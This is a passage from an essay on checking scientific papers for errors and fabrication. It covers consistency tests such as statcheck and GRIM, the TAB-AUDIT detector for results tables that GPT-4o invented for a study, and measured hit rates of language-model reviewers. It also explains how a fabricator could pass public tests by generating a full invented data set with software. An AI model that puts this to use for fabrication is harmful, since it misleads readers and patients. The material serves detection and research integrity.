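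The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes a better procedure in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* He had AI check a few dozen papers in areas he works on, and it flagged a mistake in five, including one of his own. He worked through each flag himself before writing about it, and all five mistakes were real. Five flags are too few to show that the AI is reliable, but nobody had to defend a correct paper in public.

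To be fair to authors, a specialist should therefore check each flag before anyone publishes it. The notice should state what the program found and what it assumed. A trial's authors can answer in a sentence if the notice says "The p-value of 0.048 fits only a one-sided test, and the paper doesn't mention one", whereas "statistical error" could lead readers to suspect fraud. The authors should see the notice before it is published and have time to reply. Whoever runs the audit should publish its code, data and the number of papers examined, and should withdraw a false flag where it first appeared.

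Readers are owed fairness too. A real error in a drug trial can harm patients while its authors prepare a reply, so the time allowed for a reply should depend on what is at stake. Castillo-Ramirez notes that in mathematics, corrections often never reach print and circulate only among specialists.

### From a pass to a true claim

A passed check proves that a claim is true only if the program tested the number, a false number would have failed, and the study behind the paper is sound.

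The first premise fails for any result that the program didn't read, and statcheck read only 61% of those in the hand-checked articles.

A pass does not prove that a claim is true, because numbers can agree with one another and still be false. Suppose the 21 relapses came from an interim file and the final count was 26. The analysis software would calculate every other figure from the 21, so the paper would be consistent and the sentence about a 30% reduction would report it accurately, but the true reduction would be 13%.

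Consistency checks detect an error only if it enters after the software has calculated the other numbers. A typing slip in the manuscript makes the reported numbers disagree, but a mistake in the data affects every result, so the numbers still agree. These checks are therefore better at finding typing slips than at finding the mistakes that do the most damage.

### Tables that a language model made up

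Someone who invents results can also make them agree. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tested whether invented tables differ from real ones in other ways. They gave GPT-4o the abstracts of real language processing papers and had it write new papers, including results tables for experiments nobody had run. They compared the 976 usable papers with 1,012 recent papers written by people.

The invented tables look convincing. Three doctoral students in computer science judged 50 tables, half of them invented, and scored an AUROC of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that an invented table looks more suspicious than a real one.

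TAB-AUDIT, the detection program, uses a language model to measure how predictable a table is. It computes perplexity, which is high when the model finds each next symbol hard to guess, once for the titles and labels with the numbers hidden and once for the digits alone. The main signal is the gap between the two:

mismatch = sign(d) × log(1 + |d|), where d = perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the labels

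GPT-4o imitates the usual headers and row names well, but its digits tend to be unusual for a table with those labels. The program also uses plain statistics. Invented tables repeat values more often, and their columns rise or fall more smoothly. Real tables have more cells that are the difference or percentage change between neighbouring cells. A classifier combines these signals into one score per paper.

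The program's AUROC was 0.987 on papers fabricated by GPT-4o. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of human papers, it caught 93% of the fabricated ones. On papers fabricated by a newer model, GPT-5.2, the AUROC fell only to 0.883, but the share caught fell to 22%. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated by GPT-5.2, the program would flag about 11 of them along with 51 human papers.

Huang and colleagues recommend the program only for choosing papers to review by hand and warn against treating a flag as evidence of misconduct. The score can't identify which number is false. The real papers in their test were all written by people, so the test doesn't show how the program would treat an honest paper about experiments that an AI agent actually ran.

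Publishing tests like GRIM may teach fabricators what to avoid, since anyone can read the formula and choose means that pass. A more thorough fabricator can invent a data set and calculate the statistics from it with software, and the paper will then pass GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck. A language model that can run code makes this easy.

Keeping the tests secret would still be a poor remedy. Authors can't answer a flag from a test they can't see, and honest authors use the tests to find their own mistakes before publication. Secrecy might not keep a test effective for long either, since TAB-AUDIT lost most of its catch rate when the model changed, even though no one was trying to evade it. Public tests at least push a fabricator to produce a full data set, which gives an editor more to ask for and inspect. But a pass is weak evidence that the results are real, because a careful fabricator can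 arrange one.

### Language models as readers of whole papers

A language model can compare a paper's methods, tables and conclusions, so its approval might be stronger evidence that the paper is correct than a pass from a single rule. Researchers have measured how many errors such models find, mostly by deliberately adding errors to papers.

Bianchi and colleagues used one GPT-5 call to list a paper's mistakes and a second to remove doubtful ones, for under 50 cents per paper. They then put 90 errors into copies of five papers by team members. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine learning conference and had two older models with freely available weights review them. Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each of their 30 preprints, with up to four errors per copy, ranging from second-decimal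 changes to percentages that add up to more than 100%. They compared 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, instead used errors that occurred naturally. They collected papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv with a note explaining the mistake, and let each model name up to five problems per paper.

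| Study | Errors | Hit rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 seeded | 60% | 17% of flags |
| Alharbi | 145 seeded | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, for Skepthical | 357 seeded | 71% in astrophysics, 77% in machine learning | 3% and 4% of flags |
| Zhang and Abernethy, for the best model | Natural, in 245 papers | 48% to 51% | About 70% of reported problems |

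The hit rates differ so much partly because the models and their instructions differ. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 42% of the numerical errors in those papers with the one-sentence request and 91% with detailed instructions. It wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check the papers with the detailed instructions and none with the short request.

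Alharbi's models often missed the kind of error that matters most here, a number in the abstract or introduction that contradicts the results. One model detected such errors in 1% to 3% of reviews and the other in 20% to 36%. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on economics papers that evaluate policies. With newer models, the best hit rate on papers with one error rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months. The hit rate fell when a paper contained several errors, and the models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reader.

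How much a pass lowers the chance that a paper contains a serious error depends on the reviewer's hit rate, the share of errors it finds. If that chance is 5% before review, a pass from a reviewer that finds 12% of errors lowers it to 4.4%. A pass from one that finds 99% lowers it to about 0.05%, provided that the hit rate measured on planted errors also holds for naturally occurring ones.

The false-alarm figures also need care. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 untouched astrophysics papers. About three were clearly false, which is a small share of the flags, but as many as one paper in five may have received a false one. Language models judged which flags were false, and the only human check covered the detection of seeded errors in a single paper. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.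 Zhang and Abernethy's figure of 70% depends on a strict rule that two model judges must both confirm each problem. The more lenient judge alone confirmed 55% of the best model's reports.

Tests with seeded errors probably make checkers look better than they are at catching natural ones. A seeded error usually changes one place in a paper and leaves the evidence against it intact elsewhere. Alharbi kept that evidence so that each error would be detectable. Changing the trial's "30%" to "40%" in the abstract creates this kind of error, whereas the interim file creates one with no contradiction to find. Natural errors have also survived the authors' own reading and often a referee's.

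Natural collections have their own bias, because they contain only mistakes that someone noticed and described. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the figure of about 50% is a poor estimate for current models on clinical trials.

### What the printed page leaves out

Zhang and Abernethy removed papers whose errors a reader was unlikely to find in the manuscript, such as unreliable raw data or a bug in the code. Their hit rates therefore apply only to errors that are visible in the manuscript.

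The first is biased design. If the trial's doctors gave the drug to the healthier patients, the treated group would relapse less even if the drug did nothing, and every number in the paper could still be correct. A reader can catch this if the methods section describes how patients were assigned to treatment. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. But no reader can find a flaw that the authors left out of the paper or didn't know about.

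The second is undisclosed selection among analyses. Suppose the investigators measured 20 unrelated outcomes, the drug affected none of them, and they published only the ones with p-values below 0.05. The chance of at least one such result is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

If investigators chose which results to publish, each published p-value would still match its test statistic, and a sentence citing it would still match the paper. A checker can detect the selection only by consulting other sources, such as the outcomes the investigators registered before the trial began.

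The third is wrong raw data, which may result from a faulty instrument, a mislabelled sample or invention. Access to a study's files helps with part of the problem. 程 describes an audit of papers from a 2026 machine learning conference. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released model the figure was 6.31%, which nobody could have learned from the PDF. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports on a project in which AI agents published their code and data and reviewed one another's studies. It concludes that agents are reliable checkers when they can run the code.

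Running the code still doesn't check whether the data are correct. If a nurse recorded a relapse as a missed appointment, the trial's files, code and paper would all give the same wrong count. To catch this error, someone would have to compare the records of the 51 relapses and the 69 patients listed as relapse-free with the patients' medical notes.
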